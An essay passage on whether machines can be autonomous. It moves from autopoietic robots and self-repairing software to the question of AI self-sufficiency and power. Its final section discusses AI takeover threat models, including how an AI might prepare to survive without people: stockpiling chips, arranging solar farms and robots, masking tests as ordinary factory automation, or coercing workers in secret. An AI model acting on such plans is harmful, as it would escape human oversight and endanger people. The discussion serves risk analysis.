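Some deliveries are fakes that are mislabeled or closely resemble the right part, and installing one would ruin the robot. Schwitzgebel adds these in case autopoiesis requires a system to repel intruders. They also give the robot something like the bacterium's relation to sucrose, since whether a part is compatible or ruinous depends on the particular robot. However, the bacterium's own metabolism determines what it can use, while the robot's criteria for compatibility presumably come from its designers.

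A plastic shell separates the robot from its surroundings. When internal sensors detect light coming in through cracks, the robot replaces the damaged sections. In a more demanding version, the robot operates in acid that constantly eats away the shell's coating, and small tubes release lacquer to renew it. This renewal is the robot's most cell-like feature because the robot forms the new coating itself, though from lacquer stored in a refillable bag.

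Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building all this with standard engineering, and he calls the result minimally autopoietic. He appeals to Maturana and Varela's remark that a machine's organisation "does not specify the properties of the components which realize the machine". He says the context makes clear that they meant this to include autopoietic machines. If they are right, being made of plastic does not by itself disqualify the robot. But they add in the same sentence that the organisation does specify the relations that the components must generate. In an autopoietic machine these are relations of production, so the robot's parts still have to produce one another.

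### Continuity and levels

One objection is that a cell rebuilds itself all the time, whereas the robot replaces a part only when it breaks. Schwitzgebel doubts that this matters, and offers the acid bath example for anyone who thinks it does. Organisms don't continually renew every part either. Adult humans keep renewing their skin but never regrow tooth enamel, and this doesn't make them any less alive.

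Boden would probably accept gaps in self-maintenance, since she accepts that a frozen spore might stop metabolising and still not be dead. Maturana and Varela are stricter and hold that a living system that loses its autopoiesis has disintegrated, but they need not object to replacing parts slowly in itself. Bich and Arnellos have the most reason to object, because the robot's parts, unlike molecules, don't transform one another.

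Another objection is that a human body maintains itself at several levels, as cells, as organs and as a whole, while the robot does so at only one. Schwitzgebel replies that it isn't clear why one level shouldn't be enough. A stronger reply is that requiring several levels would exclude bacteria, which are the usual example of a system that meets the standard. As Boden explains, Maturana and Varela regard the single cell as the basic case, and trees and people as higher-level systems made of cells.

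### The factory outside the loop

The objection about where the parts come from is much harder to answer. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that minds are computations, puts robots in the same class as clocks because an external agent produces and organises their components. It ties autopoiesis to Rosen's requirement that a system contain whatever makes its components. Schwitzgebel's robot finds its broken leg, orders another and fits it, but factory machines make the leg. The robot neither built those machines nor repairs them, and they would keep running without it. Fitting a delivered part helps the robot continue, so it counts as self-maintenance, but it isn't self-production.

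Schwitzgebel anticipates this, pointing out that people can't make all their own vitamins and amino acids and sometimes have them shipped to their homes. This does show that a self-producing system need not make every ingredient. Some vitamins even arrive as nearly finished parts, because the body only has to alter them slightly to make helper molecules for its enzymes.

The comparison is weaker for the leg. Amino acids are more like metal than like legs, because the body assembles them into proteins with machinery it also made. The closest human parallel to a delivered leg is a prosthetic leg. Boden says that a prosthesis, such as a cardiac pacemaker, is not strictly alive, however well it works, because the body's metabolism did not produce it. By that reasoning, every part of Schwitzgebel's robot counts as a prosthesis.

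Viruses, which Soto and Sonnenschein do not count as agents, are another difficult case for him. A virus relies on a host cell to make its proteins, but it carries the instructions for its own parts, whereas the robot, as far as we know, orders legs that somebody else designed.

Schwitzgebel also suggests that the leg could arrive in three pieces for the robot to join. The robot would then do a little of the making itself, and one can imagine it doing more, starting from motors and castings, then from wire and sheet metal, and finally from ore. A robot that starts from ore has plainly made its own leg, and it doesn't have to be made of cells to do so. But each stage requires more equipment, such as lathes, furnaces and eventually chip-making machines. If the robot doesn't also make and maintain these machines, the same objection applies to them.

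The robot as Schwitzgebel describes it doesn't meet the strict standard, and the point about vitamins doesn't change that. But it helps show that the standard depends on how much of the making, and which parts of it, happen inside the system, not on whether anything is supplied from outside. This weakens the claim that no machine could ever meet the standard.

Schwitzgebel could instead treat a whole group of robots as the system. He imagines a group of robots in different roles that recruits and ejects members to keep itself going. If such a group included and maintained the factory that makes its parts, the group would produce itself, but no single robot in it would be autonomous in this sense.

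Counting delivery as production would also make the standard too loose to pick out anything that defenders of self-production care about. Schwitzgebel says one could argue that his desktop computer is already minimally autopoietic, since it draws power, monitors itself for errors, updates its software, blocks viruses and, by acting on him, sometimes causes new parts to be installed. But if getting a person to do a repair counts as self-repair, then a cracked window partly repairs itself when the crack prompts its owner to call a glazier.

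### Software that rebuilds its own parts

The delivery problem looks easier to solve in software, where a program can write another program without any physical manufacturing. Researchers have tried this approach since the 1970s. Boden describes a 1977 simulation by Milan Zeleny in which a virtual catalyst turns pairs of simple units into links, which join into a closed membrane. The membrane lets fresh units in but keeps the catalyst from escaping, and new links fill any gaps. Boden accepts that this system is autopoietic, but neither she nor Zeleny, Maturana or Varela considered it alive, because it does not produce itself in physical space.

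Two software systems from 2026 revive the idea. Connor and Defant (2026), in *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis*, describe a set of evaluators that all respond to the same random inputs. Each evaluator keeps adjusting itself by the gap between its response and the group's average. The shared input cancels out of this gap, and Connor and Defant prove that the adjustments settle into a single stable statistical pattern. They argue that the system is therefore closed in Maturana and Varela's sense. But the evaluators and their abilities are fixed from the start, and only the adjustments change. Connor and Defant say that a car factory is not autopoietic because it produces cars and not more factories. By the same reasoning, Minary does not seem autopoietic either, because it produces adjustments and not more evaluators.

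*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) comes closer, because it describes a program that replaces its own parts. These parts communicate by text messages. The program keeps a written description of the parts it should have, and one part, the constructor, installs them. A language model can write new parts, which a tester tries out before the constructor adds them.

In one experiment, Xie stopped the machine, deleted the log that recorded one group of parts, and started it again. Dalek treats a group without a log as nonexistent, so deleting the log removed the group. The constructor compared the description with what was left and rebuilt only the missing group. The new group had the same parts and connections, but its log was empty, so that part of Dalek's history was lost. This test used a simple stand-in for the language model.

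Another experiment involved three related machines that should have been able to restart one another. When Xie killed one, its neighbour detected the failure but could not restart it, because the language model had made a small formatting error in the part that handled restarts. Xie sent in a diagnosis, the old code and the location of the fault. Within about seventy seconds, the neighbour's model wrote a corrected part and the constructor installed it. The neighbour then restarted the dead machine.

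In the hardest repair, Xie removed the part that Dalek uses to copy itself and supplied only a specification of what the part had to do. In a run that took four minutes, the language model wrote a replacement that differed from the original but did the same job, and Dalek could copy itself again. Xie ran each experiment with a live model only once, so the results show that such repairs are possible, but not how often they would succeed.

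Dalek is a real machine whose parts make and install other parts, including replacements for some of the parts involved in construction. Schwitzgebel's robot has no such parts. But Dalek still depends on outside systems, as the robot depends on an outside factory. The language model that wrote the repairs ran on a remote service, and Dalek contained only the program that called it. Xie assigns execution, storage and networking to the host computer, which runs Linux and Python, and nothing in Dalek maintains that computer.

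Xie also says explicitly that the choice of what to repair and the judgment of the result came from outside the machine. The deleted log is a partial exception, because the constructor found the damage by itself once somebody had restarted the machine, but it was still restoring a structure that Xie had asked for. Xie defines self-maintenance relative to a target fixed in advance and leaves aside how a machine might generate its own. This is a serious gap for defenders of self-production, who think that a bacterium needs nobody to specify what counts as damage. Dalek shows that a machine can rebuild its parts without having its own standard for what is worth rebuilding, though they expect to find the two together.

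Xie suggests storing such specifications inside Dalek in future so it could check its own repairs against them. Dalek would then depend less on an experimenter, but somebody would still have to write the first specification, and the change would not help with a failing disk.

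## The case that needing others does not reduce autonomy

Schwitzgebel compared his robot's delivered leg to vitamins shipped to people's homes to show that the robot maintains itself. The same kind of comparison can support a bolder claim, that the robot doesn't have to maintain itself to be autonomous. Nearly all people, like many other living things, depend on others for upkeep, yet people plainly have some autonomy. So dependence does not destroy autonomy, and premise 1 of the argument against machines is false.

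This argument from parity shows at most that dependence does not prove that a thing lacks autonomy. It does not show that any machine is autonomous. A lathe needs people to maintain it, but there are other reasons to think it doesn't govern itself. The argument also requires that its examples be autonomous, and a defender of self-production can accept that some of them are not.

### From viruses to city dwellers

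A virus outside a cell is genetic material in a protein coat, with no metabolism. Once it enters a cell, its genes redirect the cell's equipment to make the proteins for new viruses. A virus therefore has no constitutive autonomy and hardly any behaviour, though it can evolve. Hinrichs and colleagues use a framework that separates open-ended evolution from "basic autonomy", which requires a system to keep itself going with an active boundary and its own equipment for handling energy. In that framework, a system can have basic autonomy without open-ended evolution, while a virus seems closer to having open-ended evolution without basic autonomy.

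The biologist Patrick Forterre has argued that the living form of a virus is the infected cell. An infected cell has a metabolism, but nearly all of its metabolic machinery came from the host, so any autonomy belongs to the virus and the cell together. Viruses are weak support for the parity argument in any case, since Soto and Sonnenschein deny that viruses are agents.

Bacteria that live only inside insect cells are a harder case. One example is *Buchnera*, which aphids inherit from their mothers and which makes amino acids that are scarce in the aphids' diet of plant sap. *Buchnera* has a metabolism and divides, but it has lost most of the genes that its free-living relatives have, apparently including those for making the main lipids of its membrane. If a cell must make its own boundary to count as autopoietic, *Buchnera* may not count, even though bacteria are the standard example of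 autopoietic systems.

Moreno and colleagues describe how such a process can end. When one cell took in another at the origin of complex cells, the inner cell lost its autonomy because its interactions with its host became internal processes of a larger system. *Buchnera* may be partway to the same result. Its growing dependence did come with a loss of constitutive autonomy, but that happened because it lost equipment of its own, not simply because it needed an aphid.

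Maize and silk moths depend on people to reproduce. Maize kernels stay on the cob inside a husk, so the plant can hardly spread its own seed. Domestic silk moths cannot fly, and their caterpillars rely on people to bring them mulberry leaves. Without farmers, both would probably die out. But each maize plant still grows its own roots and leaves, and each caterpillar builds its own body from the leaves it eats. Dependence on farmers therefore makes the population less self-sufficient but does not reduce the constitutive autonomy of its members. Similarly, nobody thinks a mule is less able to run its own body because it cannot reproduce.

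Infants need other people for nearly everything, yet they digest milk, grow and fight off infections. They also contribute to their own upkeep by crying for help. They have constitutive autonomy but only a little behavioural autonomy.

A patient on dialysis usually has full behavioural autonomy. A machine filters the patient's blood, typically three times a week for about four hours, because the kidneys no longer can. The body neither makes nor repairs this machine, so one of its vital processes depends on a constraint from outside. But the body's other parts still produce and repair one another, and on most readings of the theory that is enough for constitutive autonomy.

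The example that best supports the parity argument is a city dweller who has never grown food. This person is not self-sufficient, but their body makes and repairs itself, and they decide how to spend their days. If autonomy required self-sufficiency, they would have no autonomy.

### The clover and the bee

Samuel Butler applied a version of the argument to reproduction in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). The narrator visits a country that has destroyed its machines and reads the treatise that persuaded people to do it. Its author argues that machines have a reproductive system, since other machines systematically make them. He answers the objection that people have to bring this about by comparing machines to red clover, which cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. Nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of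 the machines' system in the same way.

Another objection is that machines don't reproduce their own kind. A machine can make a thimble, for example, but no thimble has ever made one. The author answers that few creatures directly reproduce their own kind either, since a butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before there is another butterfly. The author concedes that machines have only "the germ of a true reproductive system at present", but asks why it should not develop.

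The reply about the butterfly is weak because the egg becomes a butterfly by its own growth, whereas a thimble never turns into a thimble-making machine. A better reply, also in the treatise, is that a complicated machine is more like a society than an individual, so we should not expect one steam engine to produce another.

Butler's clover comparison shows that an organism can reproduce through the activity of another species. But the bee only carries pollen. The clover makes the flower, the nectar and the seed, and the seed grows without the bee's help. In Butler's day, people designed the steam engine, cast its parts and assembled them, and the engine made almost none of the equipment used to build the next one. A virus is a closer match to the engine because a host cell builds its copies, but unlike the engine, the virus carries the instructions for making them.

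One could instead treat people and machines as a single system. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that a person together with a cognitive tool can be an autonomous agent, as can some groups, even though the whole isn't alive. Such a system has to be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. Tomczyk thinks it can meet these conditions because its living members produce themselves. The combined system is then autonomous because of the people in it, so this argument doesn't show that the machine itself is autonomous.

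### Control over behaviour

In *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), Boden proposed an account of autonomy that doesn't depend on making or feeding oneself, and she restated it in a 1996 chapter. She started from two conflicting intuitions. One is that a creature is less autonomous the more its surroundings determine what it does. The other, common among people who build insect-like robots, is that anything that follows a preset plan is a puppet.

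Boden's solution was to treat autonomy as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A creature is more autonomous if its responses depend on its own past as well as on what is in front of it, if it has generated the mechanisms that control it, and if it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. She describes simulated robots whose control networks evolved over many generations. If a task didn't require whiskers, the network could lose its links to them, and the eyes could take over the units that had served them. The experimenters set up the process but did not design that result.

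None of these dimensions concerns energy or spare parts. On Boden's account, the dialysis patient has lost no autonomy, and infants have little because they cannot yet reflect on what moves them, not because others feed them. She also discusses American workers who told the journalist Studs Terkel that they felt like robots, and concludes that inhuman working conditions had compromised their autonomy. Presumably most of them supported themselves, so being able to provide for oneself is not enough for autonomy in her sense.

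Not every machine counts as autonomous on this account. A factory robot that repeats one programmed movement has almost no autonomy by Boden's measure, however long it runs. A language model is harder to classify because its developers didn't write its inner mechanisms by hand, but they chose the training that produced them.

Moreno and colleagues object that it is hard to say what a higher degree of self-modification would be. Many single-celled organisms repair and reshape themselves more readily than large animals do, so they might count as more autonomous than we are. Boden could answer that she was grading the control of behaviour, and that regrowing a damaged part isn't behaviour. But her account has no units, and it offers no way to weigh one creature's richer history against another's greater capacity for reflection.

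### Fuel and obedience

The biologist David McFarland distinguished self-sufficiency from autonomy in robots. As Wawerla (2010) explains in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, a self-sufficient robot gets all the resources it needs to keep functioning in a particular environment over an extended period. Wawerla mainly means energy, so a robot can qualify without supplying all of its own upkeep, as a solar robot does in the Arctic summer. A robot is autonomous if outsiders cannot learn enough about its motives and thinking to control it. By these definitions, the Mars Exploration Rovers were self-sufficient but had little autonomy, because they ran on solar power but moved only when mission control told them to.

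The rovers show that self-sufficiency does not bring autonomy. The parity argument requires the opposite case, autonomy without self-sufficiency. Wawerla sides with the argument's opponents, because a robot that relies on an operator for fuel is open to the operator's control and therefore less autonomous. In *Artificial Autonomy in the Natural World* (1999), Kelly, Holland and colleagues, including McFarland, go further. They deny that most mobile robots are truly autonomous, because people have to supply them with energy or information. They contrast these robots with animals, the simplest of which they call "totally self-sufficient", but the silk moth is a counterexample to that contrast.

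In the textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, Pfeifer and Scheier treat dependence as a matter of degree. They say that no agent is totally autonomous, since every agent relies on things beyond its control. They also distinguish relying on an environment from relying on other agents, who may want us to do something, whereas we don't attribute intentions to an environment. Parents, for example, want their children to do their homework and can influence them, but do not control them completely.

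Pfeifer and Scheier conclude that autonomy is a relation between agents. The less A knows about B's internal state, the more autonomous B is relative to A. Learning therefore makes a robot more autonomous, because it gives the robot a history that its designer doesn't fully know. This fits parents and children quite well, but knowledge seems to be the wrong thing to measure. If a neuroscientist learned exactly how your brain worked and then did nothing, you would be as free as before. By the same measure, a faulty random circuit would make a robot more autonomous just by making it harder to predict. Control by someone else is what reduces autonomy, and knowledge is only one of the things that control requires. Another is having something to offer or withhold, which is why fuel matters.

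### Upkeep in the service of a mission

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026), an engineering account, treats needing help as normal. It describes an agent that has a mission, such as carrying passengers, and a set of operating conditions, such as a charged battery and working brakes. The agent needs fuel, maintenance and sometimes the cooperation of others. One part of its control system responds to the outside world. Another monitors the agent's own state and, when a condition fails, lists the goals that could restore that condition and picks one. If the battery is low, the options might be to recharge at one of two stations or to have the battery replaced.

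Asking for help can be one of the options an autonomous machine chooses from. Sifakis imagines a factory delivery robot whose faulty sensors have made it leave parcels in the wrong places, so that other machines and the human supervisors no longer trust it. The robot notices this and considers whether to request a sensor check, offer to make some test deliveries, or ask people to verify its work. Although it doesn't repair the sensors, Sifakis regards its behaviour as autonomous because it takes the initiative about its own condition.

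In Sifakis's account, an agent maintains itself in order to carry out its mission, whereas in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* an autonomous machine's first priority is to maintain itself. For Sifakis, then, an agent that wore itself out to finish a rescue could be working exactly as it should. One objection is that somebody else usually sets the mission, as when an autonomous car is used as a taxi without having decided to be one. Sifakis's account explains how a machine can manage its own needs competently, which is all that behavioural autonomy requires, but it would not persuade anyone who thinks that self-government includes having goals of one's own.

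### Autonomy among people

*Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* notes that the ancient Greeks used the word "autonomy" mainly for cities and states that governed themselves, and that Kant later linked it to the freedom that reason gives a person. Classical Athens still made its own laws even though it imported a large part of its grain.

Many moral philosophers now hold that dependence is also part of how people become autonomous. On relational accounts, developed especially by feminist philosophers since the 1980s, a person learns to deliberate, trust their own judgement and revise their aims by growing up among others. The legal theorist Jennifer Nedelsky argued that relationships, not isolation, make autonomy possible. A child left without care would not become more autonomous as a result.

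Disability activists in the independent living movement hold that independence means deciding what happens in your life, including how your assistants help you, and not doing everything yourself. A person who directs an assistant in cooking dinner has more say over the meal than a person who can cook but has to make whatever their employer orders. *Interdependence in Collaboration with Robots* (2018), which draws on disability studies, adds that all of us are likely to rely on others at times, and more so as we age.

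Some relational accounts are stricter. The philosopher Marina Oshana argues that people who live under someone else's power are not autonomous, even if they are content and have thought carefully about their situation. On this view, some kinds of dependence do reduce autonomy. The dialysis patient's autonomy would depend on whether patients have a right to treatment or the clinic can turn them away at will.

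These accounts undermine the idea that a machine would have to be free of people before it could be autonomous. But they explain how a creature that can already care about its life comes to govern it with other people's support, so they don't imply that support alone makes something autonomous. A photocopier with a service contract, for example, does not govern itself.

### More and less

If dependence comes in degrees, autonomy probably does too, and one possible measure of it is the range of problems a system can solve. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, treat intelligence as a continuum of this kind. They link it to flexibility, which is finding new ways to solve a familiar kind of problem, and scalability, which is being able to take on new kinds of problem. Their example of flexibility is a thirsty person, who can open the fridge, drink from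 a river or ask a waiter. Asking the waiter is as good a solution as the others, although it relies on somebody else. They also contrast a bacterium, which tracks the sugar around it, with a person, who can buy sugar, store it, and even work to stabilise world food prices. The person depends on others far more than the bacterium does, and partly for that reason can pursue far larger goals.

Current scales for AI agents grade behavioural autonomy, not self-maintenance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several. One runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs every task without oversight or control. Others grade the role that the agent or the user plays when they work together. A system could reach the top of the first scale while people still replaced its disks.

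Constitutive autonomy is harder to grade, since Varela held that a system either produces itself or does not. Froese and colleagues mention a proposal by Barandiaran and Moreno that would allow degrees, in which autonomy increases as a system generates more of its own constraints. That gives a sensible ordering of the living cases. A free-living bacterium ranks above *Buchnera*, which ranks above a virus, and the dialysis patient ranks slightly below a person with working kidneys. Present robots would be close to the bottom. A city dweller who moved to a farm would not rank any higher, because the ordering depends on how much of itself a system makes.

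### Taking things in and being made

Defenders of self-production can therefore accept most of the cases but still deny that machines are in the same position. This reply is based on López-Díaz and Gershenson's point that closure of constraints, not isolation, distinguishes autonomy.

The city dweller, the infant, the maize plant and the silk moth all meet the reply's standard because they make their own bodies from the food or care they receive. Farmers have changed maize enormously through thousands of years of breeding, but each plant still builds itself. The dialysis patient mostly meets the standard too, although a machine does the work of their kidneys. *Buchnera* is a borderline case, and the virus fails because a cell builds it.

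The parity argument fails to show that today's machines have constitutive autonomy. The cases in which we are surest of autonomy, such as the city dweller, are poor analogies for a robot because city dwellers make their own bodies. A virus is a better analogy, but we are not sure that it has any autonomy. No case on the list is both clearly autonomous and built by others from finished parts.

The argument works better against the claim that dependence removes behavioural autonomy, because who built a system is a separate question from how it now selects its actions. The reply does not show that a robot with factory-made legs cannot decide where to walk.

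### Healing and deciding

Another reply is that dependent people still maintain their own bodies. A patient in a hospital bed heals wounds, fights infections and replaces blood cells, while a robot waiting for a technician does nothing comparable. The people in all the human cases maintain themselves, as do the maize, the silk moth and, to some extent, *Buchnera*. Viruses do not, because they have no metabolism of their own.

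But either healing or self-government can exist without the other. A person in an irreversible coma may heal a cut normally but makes no decisions. Suppose, instead, that doctors replaced one organ after another with machines that technicians maintained, until only the patient's brain still repaired itself. The patient could still refuse treatment, change careers or write a will, and it would be strange for a doctor to ignore the refusal on the ground that the patient's body no longer did enough to maintain itself. In medicine and ethics, respecting someone's autonomy means respecting their decisions, however many implants they have.

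A defender of self-production can say that this patient's capacity to decide still depends on a living brain, as it does in every case we know of. That is a reason to doubt that something with no living parts could decide in the same sense. But this doubt is about what deciding requires and has nothing to do with the patient's dependence on technicians.

### Who can stop the supply

The reply that best fits ordinary worries about dependence, implicit in Wawerla and Oshana, is that what matters for autonomy is who can withdraw the support. Clover depends entirely on bees, and aphids depend on their bacteria, but neither bees nor bacteria can threaten to stop helping. A city dweller depends on thousands of farmers, drivers and shopkeepers, but no single one can dictate terms, because there is usually another shop. A dialysis patient may have only one clinic within reach, and is much more exposed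 unless the law guarantees treatment. Infants are the most exposed, which is one reason the law limits what parents may do.

The amount of help matters less than whether one party controls it, could deliberately cut it off and is free to do so. A robot that could recharge at any of a hundred competing stations would be in a better position than one that needed a single company's dock, even if both used the same amount of electricity. People who run AI systems can generally cut off the systems' electricity, and how much leverage that gives them is a question about power relations rather than the nature of machines.

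A threat to withdraw support can control only something that can respond to it. An employer can make a worker obey by threatening dismissal because the worker can foresee the consequences and choose, whereas a farmer cannot influence maize by threatening to stop watering it. Vulnerability to such threats limits what an agent can do with its autonomy, but it also shows that the agent has some. Athens relied on imported grain for generations while governing itself, and the grain became a means of control only when an enemy could stop the ships. In 405 BC the Spartans destroyed the Athenian fleet and cut off the grain ships from the Black Sea, and Athens, close to starvation, surrendered the following year.

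## The case that self-sufficiency matters for power

People who can cut off an AI system's electricity have power over it only while it cannot get electricity without them. This is why some researchers who study the risks of AI care about self-sufficiency. They want to know how much people could still do to stop AI systems that turned against them, and whether anything would restrain such systems once they no longer needed people. They take no position on whether a machine that relies on people is truly autonomous.

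### If everyone died tomorrow

Cotra (2026) gives the clearest definition in *Self-sufficient AI*. She wrote it partly because people kept arguing about whether existing models were already artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match humans at nearly all mental work. Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. "Indefinitely" means until it reaches hard physical limits, such as the number of AI systems the Earth can support.

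Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed something similar in December 2024 as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, he would count an AI as AGI if, given a robot body, it could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans had disappeared. He conceded that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference people sense between the AI they are used to, a tool that constantly needs human input, and something more like a self-sufficient form of life.

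Buterin's test is about ability, and it assumes that the AI already has a body. Cotra also requires that the robots, factories and power stations already exist and that AI systems already run them. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots while people still do that work themselves. If those people all died, the AI might not be able to build robots quickly enough to save the grid, although Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution.

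This means the same model could be self-sufficient or not, depending on how companies had deployed it. Cotra sees that as an advantage. She expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, with regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks adding no more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a delay of decades disagrees with her about something important, and that disagreement would not show up in a definition based on ability alone. Deployment also seems to be what matters for power. An AI that is able to run a power station but has no robots there still needs the station's staff, just as a less capable AI would.

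### What would have to keep running

Electricity and cooling would fail first. Data centres have backup batteries and generators, but these are meant to run for only hours or days. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so if the fans and pumps stop, they overheat within minutes and shut down. A self-sufficient population would therefore need robots at power stations, in data centres, and along the lines and transformers that connect them.

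Chips wear out more slowly. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the graphics processors that run AI last about five to seven years. At that rate, an AI population running on a million chips would need roughly 140,000 to 200,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. Making them starts with very pure quartz from a few specialised mines. Plants turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and lithography machines help to etch the circuits by projecting patterns of light onto the wafers. The mines, plants and machines also need spare parts.

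Robots would have to do most of the manual work, and they break down. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Reducers are the parts most likely to limit production. Current world output of the scarcest types would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them.

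Growth would be easier at first, because the AI systems could make their own software more efficient and fit more copies on the same chips. Cotra expects them to exhaust these gains eventually and need more mines, factories and power. Over a longer period they would have to cope with pollution from their own industry, shortages of materials, and rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. She thinks solving these problems would require scientific knowledge well beyond what humans have.

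An earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), lists 21 technologies that machines would need to sustain themselves, in five groups, including self-repair, the supply of spare parts, energy, sensing and communication. Yamakawa compiled the list with help from ChatGPT, and some items, such as the ability to follow human ethics, have little to do with upkeep. He then had ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate how hard each technology would be to achieve with different amounts of human help.

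In four of the five runs, the language models rated every technology as harder to achieve with less human help. Yamakawa concluded that full independence would probably take more than a century at the current level of technology. In the fifth run, Gemini reversed the order and rated most of the technologies easiest for AI systems working alone in space. Yamakawa warned against trusting the ratings too much. Language models produced them, and the first run used a July 2023 version of ChatGPT whose knowledge ended in 2021. The ratings are useful mainly as a record of the output of such models at the time, though the list of technologies is less dated.

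### Killing everyone too soon

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth dying in the same second. AI Impacts replies that an AI that did this to a society like ours would probably doom itself too. The grid would fail, the chips would wear out within several years, and the people who knew how to repair them would be dead. Much of what chipmakers know is unwritten. Engineers learn it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

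AI Impacts accepts that an AI might be clever enough to work out how to maintain itself without people, but thinks that the AI could be confident of its ability only after testing it, and that people would notice the tests. An AI running its own electric grid is much easier to detect than an AI lying about its goals. The AI could instead force or persuade skilled workers to help, but it would need all the relevant ones, and there are many of them in many countries.

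An AI also might not mind dooming itself. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone in the first place, but admits that an AI might commit murder-suicide, as some people do.

The lifetime of the chips matters less to this argument than it first appears, because an AI that had killed its users would no longer have to serve them. It could run on a fraction of the chips and keep the rest as spares. If it used a tenth of them at a time and the idle ones barely aged, the supply would last 50 to 70 years. Power and repairs would be more urgent problems, but an AI could prepare for those too, for example by arranging for solar farms and a stock of robots beforehand. A commenter on the AI Impacts post similarly complained that it overlooks obvious partial remedies because it doesn't consider how the AI would try to solve the problems.

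The point about tests is also weaker if companies run the tests themselves. Samsung plans to fully or almost fully automate its factories worldwide by 2030, with humanoid robots on the assembly lines and AI agents supervising them, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). An AI running a factory at its owner's request wouldn't look suspicious, and it would learn which jobs it could do without people.

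An AI's dependence on humans would restrain it only if the AI believed it could not manage alone. If it overestimated its abilities, it could kill everyone and then break down without human support. AI Impacts assumes that an AI would be cautious enough to check first whether it could manage alone.

The argument also covers only extinction, and an AI could take power without killing everybody. An AI that depended on human labor would have a reason to keep some people alive and working, but not to leave them in charge. Dictators hold power even though they rely on other people to grow food and repair roads. Cotra points out that AI systems could manipulate or coerce people into building the infrastructure the systems lacked, possibly in secret. She therefore thinks it would be a mistake to delay safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists.

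### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In a later discussion with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that things in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had visited George Mason University to see wheeled lunch-delivery robots made by a company called Starship. They worked well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits slowed their spread, rather than the lack of some invention.

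Lee and Cotra disagree about whether hardware or software limits humanoid robots more. Lee stresses the difficulty of matching the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. That is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks software is the bigger obstacle, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

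Robot hands had improved by the autumn of 2026. New Atlas' *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* describes a hand from the Chinese company Agilink that splits silk thread into strands, threads a needle and sews. Its fingertips can detect a deformation of 0.08 mm. This suggests that engineers can build hands with a fine sense of touch, but there is little evidence here on whether such a hand would survive a year of factory work. In *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) quotes Alberto Rodriguez of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, who calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" and says many designs sacrifice reliability. Boston Dynamics left the little finger off its new hand because every finger is another part that can break.

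There is evidence for Cotra's view as well. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes they had not seen before, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. They completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% using a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The change in training made a large difference, but a robot that fails 44% of household trials is not ready to look after a power station by itself.

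Timothy Lee also worries about repair. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it for ordinary work. For most jobs, he says, a simpler machine can do 90% of the work more cheaply and a person can do the rest, such as carrying over a box of parts. So he expects people and robots to keep working together for a long time.

Factories in late 2026 look much as he would predict, though less so than a year or two earlier. At the Chinese car-parts maker ZhaoFeng, about a dozen humanoids load parts with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year they handled more than 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours of running time. One robot would need about 600 hours to load that many, so the 1,000 hours is probably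 the total for the whole group. If so, each robot ran for only about 80 hours, far too little to show how long one lasts.

A Figure robot spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina placing parts for welding, and a newer model arrived in June 2026 to sort components. Vedomosti describes most such projects as trials, with larger deployments planned for later. The logistics company GXO intends to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Tesla has started making its Optimus robot in California and may ship some to customers in 2027, according to Owens's *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (2026).

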